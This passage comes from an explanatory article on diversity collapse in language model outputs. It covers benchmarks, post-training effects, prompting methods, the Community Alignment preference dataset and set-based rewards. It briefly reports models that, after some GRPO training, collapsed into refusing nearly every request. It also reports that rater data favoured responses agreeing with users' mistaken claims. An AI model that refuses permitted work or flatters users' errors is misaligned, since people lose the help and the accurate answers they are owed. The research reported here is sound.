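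The software sorts a model's responses into classes one at a time. It compares each new response with one randomly chosen member of every existing class, adds it to the first class that matches, and starts a new class if none does. Errors can build up. If the classifier misjudged 21% of pairs at random, ten copies of the same answer would count as about 2.1 distinct answers on average, and ten entirely different answers as about 5.4. Some models scored outside that range, so the classifier must make fewer errors on easy pairs, but the calculation suggests that the counts understate the differences between models.

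### Two scores

The first score, distinct_k, is the number of classes among k responses. It ignores quality, so a model could score well with responses that are all different but useless. The second, utility_k, also accounts for how good each response is and how long a user keeps asking for more.

Its model of the user comes from rank-biased precision, a search measure that Moffat and Zobel published in 2008. As in the later novelty- and rank-biased precision, readers go on from each result to the next with a fixed probability p. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the relevance of each result, the score is

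(1 − p) × (r₁ + p × r₂ + p² × r₃ + …)

NoveltyBench replaces relevance with a quality score u from 1 to 10, and sets it to zero for any response whose class has already appeared:

utility_k = (1 − p) / (1 − p^k) × (u₁ + p × u₂ + … + p^(k−1) × u_k)

The fraction at the front rescales the total, so that k different responses of quality 10 score exactly 10. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues set p to 0.8. Suppose five responses fall into classes A, A, B, A and C, and each has a quality of 8:

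| Response | Class | Chance that the user sees it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | A | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | B | 0.64 | 5.12 |
| 4 | A | 0.512 | 0 |
| 5 | C | 0.41 | 3.28 |

The contributions add up to 16.4. Multiplying by 0.2 / (1 − 0.8⁵), or 0.297, gives a utility of about 4.9. Five different responses of the same quality would have scored 8.

α-nDCG, with α at its usual 0.5, would have given the second and third A half and a quarter of the credit of the first. Here they earn nothing, as they would in α-nDCG with α at 1. Utility also needs no ideal list, and a model that repeats one answer ten times scores only 22% of the answer's quality.

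Neither score uses an intent distribution, so a model asked about "UPS" would score the same whether it started with the university or the parcel service. The assumed user also never stops because an answer was good enough, unlike the users in Cooper's example.

The score depends too much on the order of the responses, which is arbitrary because the model draws them independently. The same five responses would have scored 5.8 in the order A, B, C, A, A, but only 4.6 in the order A, A, A, B, C. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* removes this effect with a measure called diversity coverage. It adds up the quality of the distinct answers and divides the sum by the total that the same number of responses would reach if they were all different and had the highest possible quality. The example scores 24 out of 50, or 48%, in any order.

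### Results for the models of 2024 and later

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues tested 20 models, nearly all from 2024, at a temperature of 1. These are the averages for some of them over ten samples per prompt:

| Model | Distinct answers | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.20 | 3.39 |
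| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Most of the large models gave two or three distinct answers in ten responses. The paper prints five of GPT-4o's responses to a question about the best car to get in 2023, and all five recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. Eight of the researchers answered the same question and named eight different cars.

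Small models often produced more variety than large ones from the same developer, though GPT-4o produced more than its smaller version. The smallest Llama had the highest count of distinct answers but a low utility score, because many of its answers were poor. The three Gemma models had the highest utility scores, which may be partly because the model that graded quality is a version of Gemma 2 and could favor responses in a familiar style.

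NoveltyBench scores for the leading models of 2026 are scarce. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) includes NoveltyBench in a table of several creativity tests, with scores for Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Flash but none for Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some researchers reuse the prompts but change the measure. For example, *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) scores the responses by the distances between their embeddings, and those scores cannot be compared with NoveltyBench's count of classes.

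Related measurements suggest that newer models still repeat themselves. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for metaphors on 12 subjects, 50 times each. Two responses from the same model on the same subject had an average similarity of 0.805, about what Jiang and colleagues had found for earlier models.

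The narrowness also depends on the request. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) analyzes about 1.1 million poems by 16 current open-weight models. The models often repeated themselves on common forms and subjects but came close to human diversity on unusual prompts. The paper concludes that models can write varied poems but avoid it, and calls this "model laziness".

### Why post-training narrows the answers

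The example based on Cooper's numbers showed how training on average scores can favor the majority's answer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that answers would narrow even if everyone found them equally useful, because human raters prefer familiar text. They call this typicality bias and model it by adding a term to the reward:

reward = usefulness + b × log P(response)

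Here P is the probability that the pretrained model gives the response, which serves as a measure of how typical it is, and b is the strength of the bias. With the usual penalty β for moving away from the pretrained model, the best attainable distribution is proportional to

P(response)^(1 + b/β) × exp(usefulness/β)

Among equally useful responses, only the first factor matters. If b equals β, training squares each probability and rescales, just as a temperature of 0.5 did for the three meanings of "UPS".

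The estimates of b come from 6,874 pairs of responses in a dataset where people had rated both correctness and overall helpfulness. The two responses in each pair had the same correctness rating, but raters still tended to find the more probable one more helpful. The estimate of b was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which pretrained model was used to calculate the probabilities. Some of the raters' preference may not be bias, since a more probable response may also be clearer or better organized, which correctness ratings don't measure.

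Training data can reduce the variety of a model's answers before raters are involved. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed three versions of Olmo 3, an open model with copies released from every stage of training. The Think version first learned from examples of step-by-step reasoning written by two other models. The Instruct version started from the model this first stage produced, then learned from a broader set of examples. Both versions then trained on pairs of better and worse responses, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which the model receives rewards for responses it writes itself. The third version, RL-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

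The researchers sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and measured diversity by the average distance between embeddings. The table shows the change at each stage as a share of the pretrained model's diversity:

| Version | Learning from examples | Learning from pairs | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
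| RL-Zero | | | −7% | 93% |

Think lost most of its diversity while imitating the two models. Instruct regained some of that diversity from its broader examples, then lost more when it learned from pairs. No single training method accounts for both patterns, so the data must also matter. Its effects can be very specific. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced AI fiction's recurring use of the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

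Some of the diversity was lost because the models made fewer mistakes, which doesn't hurt users. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct responses, 83% of the drop remained on a test of following precise instructions and 38% on a programming test. Post-training also made the Think and Instruct versions' stories much better. Another language model rated them better than the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time, compared with about half the time for RL-Zero's.

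The collapse can be hard for a user to see from the wording. On story prompts, Think's vocabulary became much more varied than the pretrained model's, even as its stories became more similar, with the average distance between their embeddings falling from 0.54 to 0.20.

### Ways to get more variety

Developers disagree about how much can be done without retraining. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* reports that changing the sampling settings or the prompt was not enough to restore variety in book reviews and code. Karouzos and colleagues also conclude that changes made after training cannot solve the problem alone. But the change they tested was making the reasoning model answer without reasoning first, and there is no particular reason to expect this to make its answers more varied.

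Zhang, Diddee and colleagues tried four methods on their 100 handwritten prompts, with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Pro each giving eight answers. Rewording the prompt each time or instructing the model to give every user a novel answer helped only a little compared with plain resampling. Asking for a different answer while keeping the earlier ones in the conversation worked far better, and all three models then roughly matched the variety of the eight researchers' answers. But this method requires the model to write its answers one after another. In *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, Troshin, Saparina and colleagues found that both this approach and listing several answers at once gave more diverse responses than separate sampling with the same budget.

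Verbalized sampling, proposed by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, involves prompting the model for a list of answers with a probability for each. A typical prompt requests five responses sampled at random from the full distribution. A variant requests only responses with a probability below 0.10, which brings in less typical ones.

The researchers reason that a post-trained model gives the most typical reply to any request. For "Tell me a joke about coffee", that reply is one particular joke, but for a request for several jokes and their probabilities, it is a varied list, which should resemble the range of jokes the model saw in pretraining. In one test, the probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet gave for US states closely matched how often the states' names occur in a public pretraining dataset. Models that were simply asked to name a state kept answering California and Texas.

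On poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests, measured with embeddings. People also rated pairs of responses from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One response at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list accounted for nearly all of the improvement on jokes, while the probabilities accounted for most of it on poems and stories. Larger models gained more than smaller ones.

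If the stated probabilities follow pretraining data, using them as the intent distribution for IA-Select would have the same weakness as counting web pages.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* found that answer quality fell as a list went on, and that answers models gave one at a time were better on average. When 18 open models each listed 50 answers to WildChat prompts, the one with the best diversity coverage overall had only 1 billion parameters. About 43 of its 50 answers were distinct, but their average quality was 3.0. Choosing the best model for each prompt raised average quality to 4.5 and coverage from 23.8% to 33.0%, even though fewer of the answers were distinct. A selector trained to predict the best model reached 26.3% coverage.

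A method by Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, keeps the samples independent, so a developer can draw them all at once. It tells the model to write a random string of characters and use it to decide on an answer. The model might list some options, add up the numerical codes of the characters and use the total to pick one. The researchers compared it with other methods on NoveltyBench's 100 handwritten prompts, taking eight samples from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1:

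| Method | Distinct answers out of 8 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a diverse answer, temperature 0.6 | 4.70 | 5.17 |
| Same request, temperature 1.0 | 5.57 | 6.03 |
| Reworded prompts | 5.63 | 5.57 |
| Random string | 6.19 | 5.92 |

On the 1,000 WildChat prompts, the random string raised the count of distinct answers from 3.39 to 5.25. It also helped DeepSeek-R1 choose among three options in set proportions, bringing it 91% closer to the target of 10%, 20% and 70% on the researchers' measure. A developer who knew what share of users wanted each meaning of "UPS" could use the string to make the model match those shares, although ordinary software could also pick a meaning at random in those proportions and tell the model to write about it.

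### The dispute over the Artificial Hivemind

Jiang and colleagues, whose *Artificial Hivemind* introduced the Infinity-Chat prompts, found that different models often give similar answers, which limits the variety users can get by using several models. The paper details results for 25 models, each of which answered 100 open-ended prompts 50 times. For 79% of model-prompt pairs, the average similarity between a model's own responses was above 0.8. Between different models, average similarities ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Models from different companies sometimes used identical phrases, as when DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began part of a product description with "Elevate your iPhone with our".

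Their best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. In a two-dimensional plot, the responses of all 25 models appeared to form two clusters, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

Schaeffer and colleagues reexamined these findings using new responses and the original responses of 43 models, shared by Jiang and colleagues. They had a language model label what each response compared time to. In the original data, 90.2% of responses mentioned a river and only 3.3% weaving, with many rarer comparisons making up the rest. The responses therefore look more concentrated than two equal clusters would, but the models do already produce alternatives. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

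Their more general objection concerns the meaning of 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had compared their scores with pairs of responses to unrelated prompts, which have similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same prompt will score higher than that, because they share a subject and often a format. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief:

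| Pairs of responses | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, as Jiang and colleagues reported | 81% | 61% |
| Same prompt, different clusters of embeddings | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, different ideas as labeled by a language model | 54% | 20% |

Up to a third of the pairs with different ideas pass the threshold meant to show convergence. But the original pairs pass it two to three times as often, so shared subjects and formats do not fully explain the similarity. The figures in the first row come from min-p, a sampling method intended to increase variety, and they were at least as high under ordinary sampling.

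Jiang and colleagues also concluded from the weak effect of min-p that the solution must come from training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one sampling method is little evidence about others, and that the evidence for min-p's benefits was already poor. They tried five new wordings of the metaphor prompt, such as asking the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery. All five increased the spread of the embeddings. Among responses that could be classified, the share expressing the most common idea also fell, from 48% to about 35% under the strongest wordings.

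However, the number of different ideas barely changed. It rose from 3.3 to 4.0 with the poet prompt, on a measure that counts equally common ideas fully and rare ones less, and that rise could easily be chance. The labeling model also failed to classify about twice as many responses as before. This result fits NoveltyBench's finding that a general request for novelty does little, and again shows that responses can be more spread out without including more distinct answers. The methods that produced the most distinct answers showed the model its earlier answers, gave it a source of randomness, or had it write a list.

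The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* says that the unrelated pairs are not a matched baseline. It now describes training as one part of the solution, alongside changes to how models generate text.

### Comparing models with people

Neither side of the dispute measured how similar people's answers to these prompts would be. Comparing time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, so a group of people might favor it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts online, but left the answers out of the results because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

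NoveltyBench compares models with people on its 100 handwritten prompts, but the human answers come from only eight people at one institution. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues expect that a more mixed group would give more varied answers. They also note that one person asked repeatedly for the best car would probably keep giving the same answer. A group is the better comparison for a chatbot that answers many people, since the concern is that everyone will get the same recommendation.

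Human answers are the wrong standard for some prompts. When the eight researchers rolled an imaginary 20-sided die, none of them gave a number below 7. Eight rolls of a fair die would turn out that way only about 6% of the time. A model can also vary too much, which *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) treats alongside the loss of variety. A measure therefore needs a target for each kind of prompt. For a die, the target is an equal chance for every number, and for recommendations it might be the range of answers from a large group of people.

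It also needs a method of grouping responses that has been checked against human judgments. NoveltyBench's classifier meets this requirement better than a similarity threshold because it was trained on human labels, though these came from the benchmark's own authors. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend checking other automatic measures against human judgments too, using real users' prompts with many responses to each.

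Unlike NoveltyBench, the dataset ProtoQA records the share of people who gave each answer. *Improving the Diversity of LLM Outputs without a Trade-off* (Sato, 2026) explains that ProtoQA's creators asked 100 people questions such as what people usually do before leaving for work. Of these, 43 said shower, 30 said breakfast and 7 said lock the door. A model that gives all three answers earns 80 points, while one that says "shower" three times earns 43. Like IA-Select, this score weights coverage by popularity, but it takes the weights from people's answers.

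Sato used ProtoQA to test arithmetic sampling, a way of drawing several samples without changing the model's probabilities. If all possible responses are arranged around a circle, each taking up space in proportion to its probability, independent sampling picks random points on the circle, and several may land on the same response. Arithmetic sampling picks one random point and spaces the rest evenly around the circle. Ten such samples are certain to include any response with a probability of at least 10%, whereas ten independent samples would miss a 10% response 35% of the time.

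With three answers per question, evenly spaced samples covered about 2 to 4 percentage points more of the human answers than independent samples did. Rearranging the circle so that words with similar meanings were neighbors added at most another 0.33 points. The four models had at most 7 billion parameters, so larger models may gain more or less. ProtoQA's shares record what people would say, which can differ from what they would like to read. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for gift ideas may most want ideas that few people would think of.

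## Community Alignment: choosing candidate responses for people with different values

A varied pool of candidates can be useful even if the user never sees most of it. Search engines commonly personalize results by taking the first results of an ordinary search, perhaps 50 or 100, and reordering them for each person. If a user who often reads about zoology searches for "jaguar", the search engine can move pages about the animal to the top, but only if those first results include some. Radlinski and Dumais (2006), in *Improving Personalized Web Search using Result Diversification*, pointed out that the benefit of reordering depends partly on how many results there are to reorder and how diverse they are.

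In a patent filed the same year, *Diversifying search results for improved search and personalization* (2010), the two researchers and Eric Horvitz describe a remedy. In their example, a user types "traffic" to find the band Traffic, but the top 50 results are about road traffic and air traffic control. The system looks up what other people searched for shortly after typing the same word, such as "traffic music" or "traffic report Washington". It then requests ten results for "traffic" and ten for each of several follow-ups, instead of 100 for "traffic" alone. A second program selects or reorders the results using information about the user.

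The system can use the most common follow-ups. It can also skip follow-ups that resemble one another, or favor those that people seldom rephrase again, presumably because they found what they wanted. The list the user sees may be entirely about the band, as long as it is drawn from a diverse pool.

### Raters can choose only what they see

The raters whose choices guide post-training also usually choose from no more than four candidate responses. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, argue that these candidates limit what a model can learn, just as the first 50 results limit personalized search. In their example, some users who write "I'm struggling with a loss" would like a reply that draws on their faith, while others would prefer a secular one. If the model almost never writes the religious reply, a developer who later tries to personalize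 the model will have no record of who wanted one.

To find out how often this happens, the researchers, most of them at Meta, compared people's choices with models' responses. They used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had identified as the main ways in which answers to the World Values Survey differ:

- Traditional values emphasize religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride. Secular-rational values give these less weight and emphasize reason and individual choice.
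- Survival values emphasize economic and physical security and go with low trust and tolerance. Self-expression values emphasize the environment, gender equality, acceptance of foreigners and a say in public decisions.

The researchers picked four dimensions from earlier work, then asked about 200 people in each of five countries to judge sample responses and write some of their own. Two of the dimensions, individualism and views on gender roles, best distinguished what people preferred.

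### The survey in five countries

For the main survey, the polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Who were the Normans?" and "Help me talk to my mom," and chose one of four responses to each. One was the ordinary response from Meta's Llama 3.3. Of the other three, two took opposite ends of a dimension and one took a balanced position between them. About 70% of the prompts used one of Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions.

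Llama also wrote the other three responses, when told to take different perspectives on a dimension. The researchers selected and labeled these responses by hand, looking for the dimension that produced the most clearly distinct and equally plausible responses to each prompt. The survey therefore shows how people choose when a difference in values is easy to see, but the difference may be harder to see in most pairs of responses.

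Choosing the secular-rational or self-expression response scored 1, the balanced response 0.5, and the traditional or survival response 0. A person's position on each dimension was the average of their scores on it. Positions varied widely within every country, with most people near the middle, but hardly differed between countries, even though the same dimensions separate countries in the World Values Survey. The researchers suggest this is because their prompts were everyday and non-political. For such prompts, giving each country its own model would do little to serve people with different preferences.

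The researchers then had 21 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, answer the same prompts 20 times each at a temperature of 1. GPT-4o judged which side of the balanced response each answer fell on. In English, nearly all the models favored secular-rational and self-expressive values. They favored the same values in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less consistently. In Hindi, some shifted toward traditional and survival values. For example, when asked for an introduction to a paper about Wikipedia, a small Llama model wrote about inclusivity and civic engagement in English, but about free access, neutrality and saving time in Hindi. The researchers suggest that developers could get more variety by generating responses in another language and translating them back, but they did not test this.

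### What the 41% means

Zhang, Milli and colleagues report that the models' English responses matched the preferences of only 41% of people. They counted the people whose score on each of the two dimensions was at least as high as the lowest score any model got on that dimension.

This figure leaves out every choice of Llama's ordinary response because that response usually leaned toward secular-rational or self-expression values, and including it would have given one side two of the four options. But people chose it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Without those choices, an American's position on each dimension is based on only about three choices on average.

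Averages of three choices vary a lot by chance. If everyone had picked at random among the three remaining responses, and the lowest-scoring models were exactly in the middle of each dimension, about 40% of people would still score at least as high as those models on both. People presumably did not choose at random, but it's unclear how many of the 41% have consistently different values and how many made choices that vary from one prompt to the next. The other 59% would not necessarily be unhappy with the models' responses, either. When the researchers put the excluded choices back, people's positions shifted toward self-expression, though many remained on the survival side.

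The composition of the candidate sets is better evidence because it doesn't depend on scoring individuals. On average across the models, four independent samples included at least one response with traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one with survival values 30%. As with the metaphors about time, raising the temperature made the wording more random but did not reliably make the content more varied.

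The judge's errors are unlikely to explain these low figures. On the hand-labeled survey responses, it was 80% to 84% accurate at distinguishing traditional from secular-rational values and 88% to 91% accurate at distinguishing survival from self-expression values. Even if no response were traditional, half of all sets of four would appear to contain a traditional response if the judge mislabeled 16% of responses at random.

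### Writing four responses together

To improve coverage, the researchers asked one model for all four candidates at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The prompt did not mention the two dimensions. Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and coverage of survival values rose from 30% to 53%.

They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. Suppose a model answers the prompt about loss with a religious message 4% of the time. Four independent samples will all be secular 85% of the time, since earlier secular replies don't make a religious one more likely. A developer would need 23 independent samples for a 60% chance of including a religious one, far more than a rater could compare. A model that writes the whole set in one response can avoid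 repeating its secular reply. The determinantal point process described earlier has a similar effect, but it only selects from a pool, while a prompt can also produce responses that the pool would lack.

For example, when given the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", four independent samples from GPT-4o all began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When GPT-4o wrote four responses together, one encouraged a break, another offered to talk through the task, a third warned that chatting might be another way to delay, and the last remarked that life isn't all about productivity. These differences don't fit neatly into either dimension, which suggests that the method can produce other kinds of variety. But it doesn't always work. All four responses that Qwen2.5 wrote together for this prompt favored taking a break.

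### Training on each kind of candidate set

To test whether better candidates lead to better training, the researchers used 6,071 opening prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which 1,500 people discussed their values and other subjects with chatbots. They compared three sources of candidates: independent samples from Llama 3.3, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and sets of responses that Llama 3.3 generated together. GPT-4o stood in for the raters and, for each of the four values, picked the candidate that best expressed it.

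They then tried to steer two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, toward each value in four ways. They put ten examples of preferred responses in the prompt, trained the model to imitate preferred responses, or followed that training with either GRPO or direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. The same judge compared each adapted model's responses with the original model's. The table shows the adapted models' win rates, averaged over the four values and both model sizes, where 50% means no change.

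| Method | Independent samples, one model | Independent samples, 21 models | Written together, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 50% | 52% | 60% |
| Imitation | 51% | 55% | 69% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 55% | 58% | 81% |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 53% | 56% | 75% |

Using 21 models added little because nearly all of them leaned the same way. They did help with survival values, for which the three training methods reached 60% to 65%. Writing the candidates together, however, raised this to 74% to 88%.

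Writing candidates together also helped with values that ordinary responses already express. If all four candidates are secular, choosing the most secular one gives little information about what makes it secular. Including a traditional candidate makes the difference clear. The gains were smallest for secular-rational values, though, where the best win rate was 70%. In an exception to the overall pattern, when the researchers steered the smaller model toward survival values with examples in the prompt, candidates written together gave a win rate of 43%, compared with 49% for the 21 models.

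The GRPO comparison was not always even, because the researchers often gave models learning traditional or survival values from independent samples a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model. Without it, these models tended to collapse into refusing requests, and some answered "no" to almost everything. The stronger penalty also limited how much they could learn. Where the penalties were equal, candidates written together still did better. For traditional values on the smaller model, they raised the win rate from 51% to 83%.

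Some of the improvement may come from responses that announce their values. When asked whether organic food is healthier than genetically modified food, one model steered toward secular-rational values began "From a critical and nuanced perspective" and called itself a critical thinker. It then gave much the same balanced overview as a model steered with independent samples. A judge looking for secular-rational values could reward the announcement.

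Wu and Bodhwani argue that any claim about pluralism must state whose preferences define success. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used GPT-4o's preferences for both training and testing. Even if GPT-4o's choices reflect the values poorly, this is enough to show that a method cannot learn a preference from candidates that don't differ in the relevant way, but not that people with those values would prefer the new models. Zhang, Milli and colleagues consider their positive result weaker than their negative one because they tested only two dimensions.

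### The dataset

The researchers then collected people's preferences and released them as Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons, each a choice among four responses. Raters first judged responses to prepared prompts and then wrote their own prompts, continuing each conversation for two to four turns. In the first turn, three of the responses came from a request for diverse values and the fourth was Llama's ordinary response. In later turns, Llama wrote all four together, now with instructions not to open with phrases such as "As a X" or "From Y perspective".

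| | Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per rater | Unknown | 6 | 26 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

Raters also explained their choices in 44% of the comparisons. They came from the same five countries as the survey participants but were not nationally representative. They all needed some English to read the instructions. In India, 69% of raters were men. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that many needed help by video call. The researchers identified a subset of 2,215 raters that roughly matches each country's targets for age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance it by education.

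The prompts with at least ten raters come closer to recording how many people want each alternative than the other chatbot datasets described so far. But ten raters can easily miss a less common preference. Llama generated the prepared prompts, so the raters had not asked those questions themselves. The share of raters choosing each response also reflects preferences among only the four responses offered, which may not include what a rater wanted most.

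*MixDPO* (2026) uses the dataset as an example of varied preferences, testing a modified form of DPO on it and on PRISM, with Anthropic's data as a more uniform comparison. It describes the dataset's prompts as designed to draw out judgments about cultural values. That description fits the prompts raters wrote about their own values better than the prepared prompts, because the instructions for generating the prepared ones ruled out politics, human rights and health.

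Developers may not want a model to learn some of the preferences in such data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines whether the dataset's US raters favored responses that agreed with the user. For invalid factual claims, they favored the more agreeable response in 29.3% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.2%. For contested claims that users made about themselves, they favored the more agreeable response in 20.2% and the less agreeable one in 34.5%. A set of candidate responses that includes more points of view may also include one that endorses a user's mistake.

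### Whether people want the responses written for them

A response can express a group's values without being one that its members would choose. In the survey, Americans picked Llama's ordinary response more often than the other three combined, each of which was written to express a position on values. They may have shared the ordinary response's values, found it clearer, or thought the others expressed their point of view too heavily. The survey cannot distinguish these explanations because the researchers inferred people's values from their choices. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have chosen for reasons unrelated to the dimensions.

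The categories are also broad. "Traditional" covers religion, obedience to authority and national pride, but a religious person may care little about the other two. If a model writes one response for everyone in this category, it may produce a stereotype that fits few of them, and the category would still count as covered.

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) object instead that Community Alignment records preferences between generic chatbot responses without isolating the values behind them, and that it includes few non-Western countries. They count three, but only Brazil and India, of the dataset's five countries, could be considered non-Western. They built their own dataset from the Integrated Values Survey, which asked representative samples of people in 92 countries about their values. They used language models to turn the answers of 2,000 respondents from 20 countries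 into about 500,000 examples, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one.

They used these examples to train a separate version of Llama 3.1 for each of five countries. These models matched the countries' cultural profiles in an independent study of managers better than a model trained on Community Alignment did. The datasets' different aims may partly explain this. Zhang, Milli and colleagues had found little difference between countries on everyday prompts, so their data may contain little about what distinguishes one country from another. A simple classifier given a respondent's answers to the Integrated Values Survey, however, could identify which of the five countries they came from with 89% accuracy, compared with 20% by chance. The values that distinguish countries in the survey may matter little for everyday requests, such as writing a wedding toast.

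Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues also showed pairs of responses to 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan, who generally judged those from the PLURAL-trained models more typical of their country's values. The researchers asked about typical values instead of personal preferences because their groups of evaluators were too small to represent each country. But people may not want a response that they recognize as typical of their country. A model that matches the national average may also neglect people who differ from it, which is the problem Community Alignment's varied candidates were meant to solve.

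A more direct test would measure people's values before showing them responses. Those with traditional values could then choose among three unlabeled responses: a model's ordinary response, one the model wrote to express traditional values, and one written by a person who holds those values. If they usually chose the ordinary response, adding more "traditional" candidates would raise measured coverage without serving them any better.

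## Training a model to return several answers at once

A search engine can also learn a diverse list from its users' clicks, with no record of their values or intents. Radlinski, Kleinberg and Joachims (2008) did this in *Learning Diverse Rankings with Multi-Armed Bandits* by giving each position credit only for clicks from users who had not clicked a higher result. Developers have since trained language models to write several answers in one response and rewarded them for the whole set. What the model learns depends on how the reward divides credit among the answers, as it does for the search engine's results.

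### Ranked bandits

A multi-armed bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". It has to try every option often enough to find the good ones, but should mostly use the best it has found so far. The ranked bandits method runs a separate copy of such an algorithm for each position in the results for one query:

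1. The first copy picks a document for first place, the second copy picks one for second place, and so on. If a copy picks a document that is already in the list, the engine shows an arbitrary other document instead.
2. The user reads from the top and clicks the first result that looks relevant, or leaves without clicking.
3. The copy that picked the clicked document receives a reward of 1, and all the others receive 0.

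Suppose again that 60% of people who type "UPS" want the parcel service, 30% the power supply and 10% the university, and that everyone clicks the first page about their subject. A parcel page in first place gets an average of 0.6 clicks per search, more than any other page would, so the first copy learns to show it. People who want the parcel service click that page and stop, so in second place another parcel page would get no clicks, a power supply page 0.3 and a university page 0.1. The second copy therefore learns to show the power supply page and the third the university page, without anyone specifying that "UPS" has three meanings.

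This is greedy selection, with clicks in place of IA-Select's estimates, and a similar guarantee applies. Over T searches with n candidate documents and k positions, the expected number of users who click something is at least

(1 − 1/e) × OPT − a term that grows no faster than k√(Tn log n)

OPT is the number of users who would have clicked if the engine had known every user's preferences in advance and shown the best fixed set of k documents throughout. The second term is a limit on the clicks lost while the engine learns. It grows more slowly than the number of searches, and with 100 times as many searches, the limit per search is a tenth as large. The guarantee holds even if users' interests change over time.

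Radlinski and colleagues tested the method only in simulations, with 20 users, 50 documents and five positions. It served more users than a ranking by popularity. A simpler method tries every document a fixed number of times in each position and keeps the best. With 1,000 tries per document in each position, it came close to the ideal list, but this required 250,000 searches for the same query. *Ranked Bandits in Metric Spaces* (Slivkins, Radlinski and Gollapudi, 2013) later used similarities between documents to make the approach practical for large collections.

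A chatbot developer could rarely use the algorithm directly, because few prompts recur thousands of times and the candidate responses are not a fixed list. The rule for giving credit is easier to reuse, because a developer could apply it to any set of responses if the training data showed which of them would satisfy each user.

### Rewarding a set by its correct answers

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3, to reason once and then give three different answers. They used a version of GRPO with the reward

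reward = number of the model's answers that are in the set of correct answers

If any two answers are the same, the whole response gets no reward. When a question has only one correct answer, the reward is 1 if any of the three answers is right, as in pass@k.

A second version also has the model state its confidence in each answer, from 0 to 1. It subtracts a penalty, the average of

(confidence − 1)² for each correct answer and (confidence − 0)² for each wrong one

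Because the penalty is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), the model minimizes its average penalty by stating the actual chance that the answer is right. If that chance is 40%, a stated confidence of 0.4 gives an average penalty of 0.24, while 0.9 gives 0.49.

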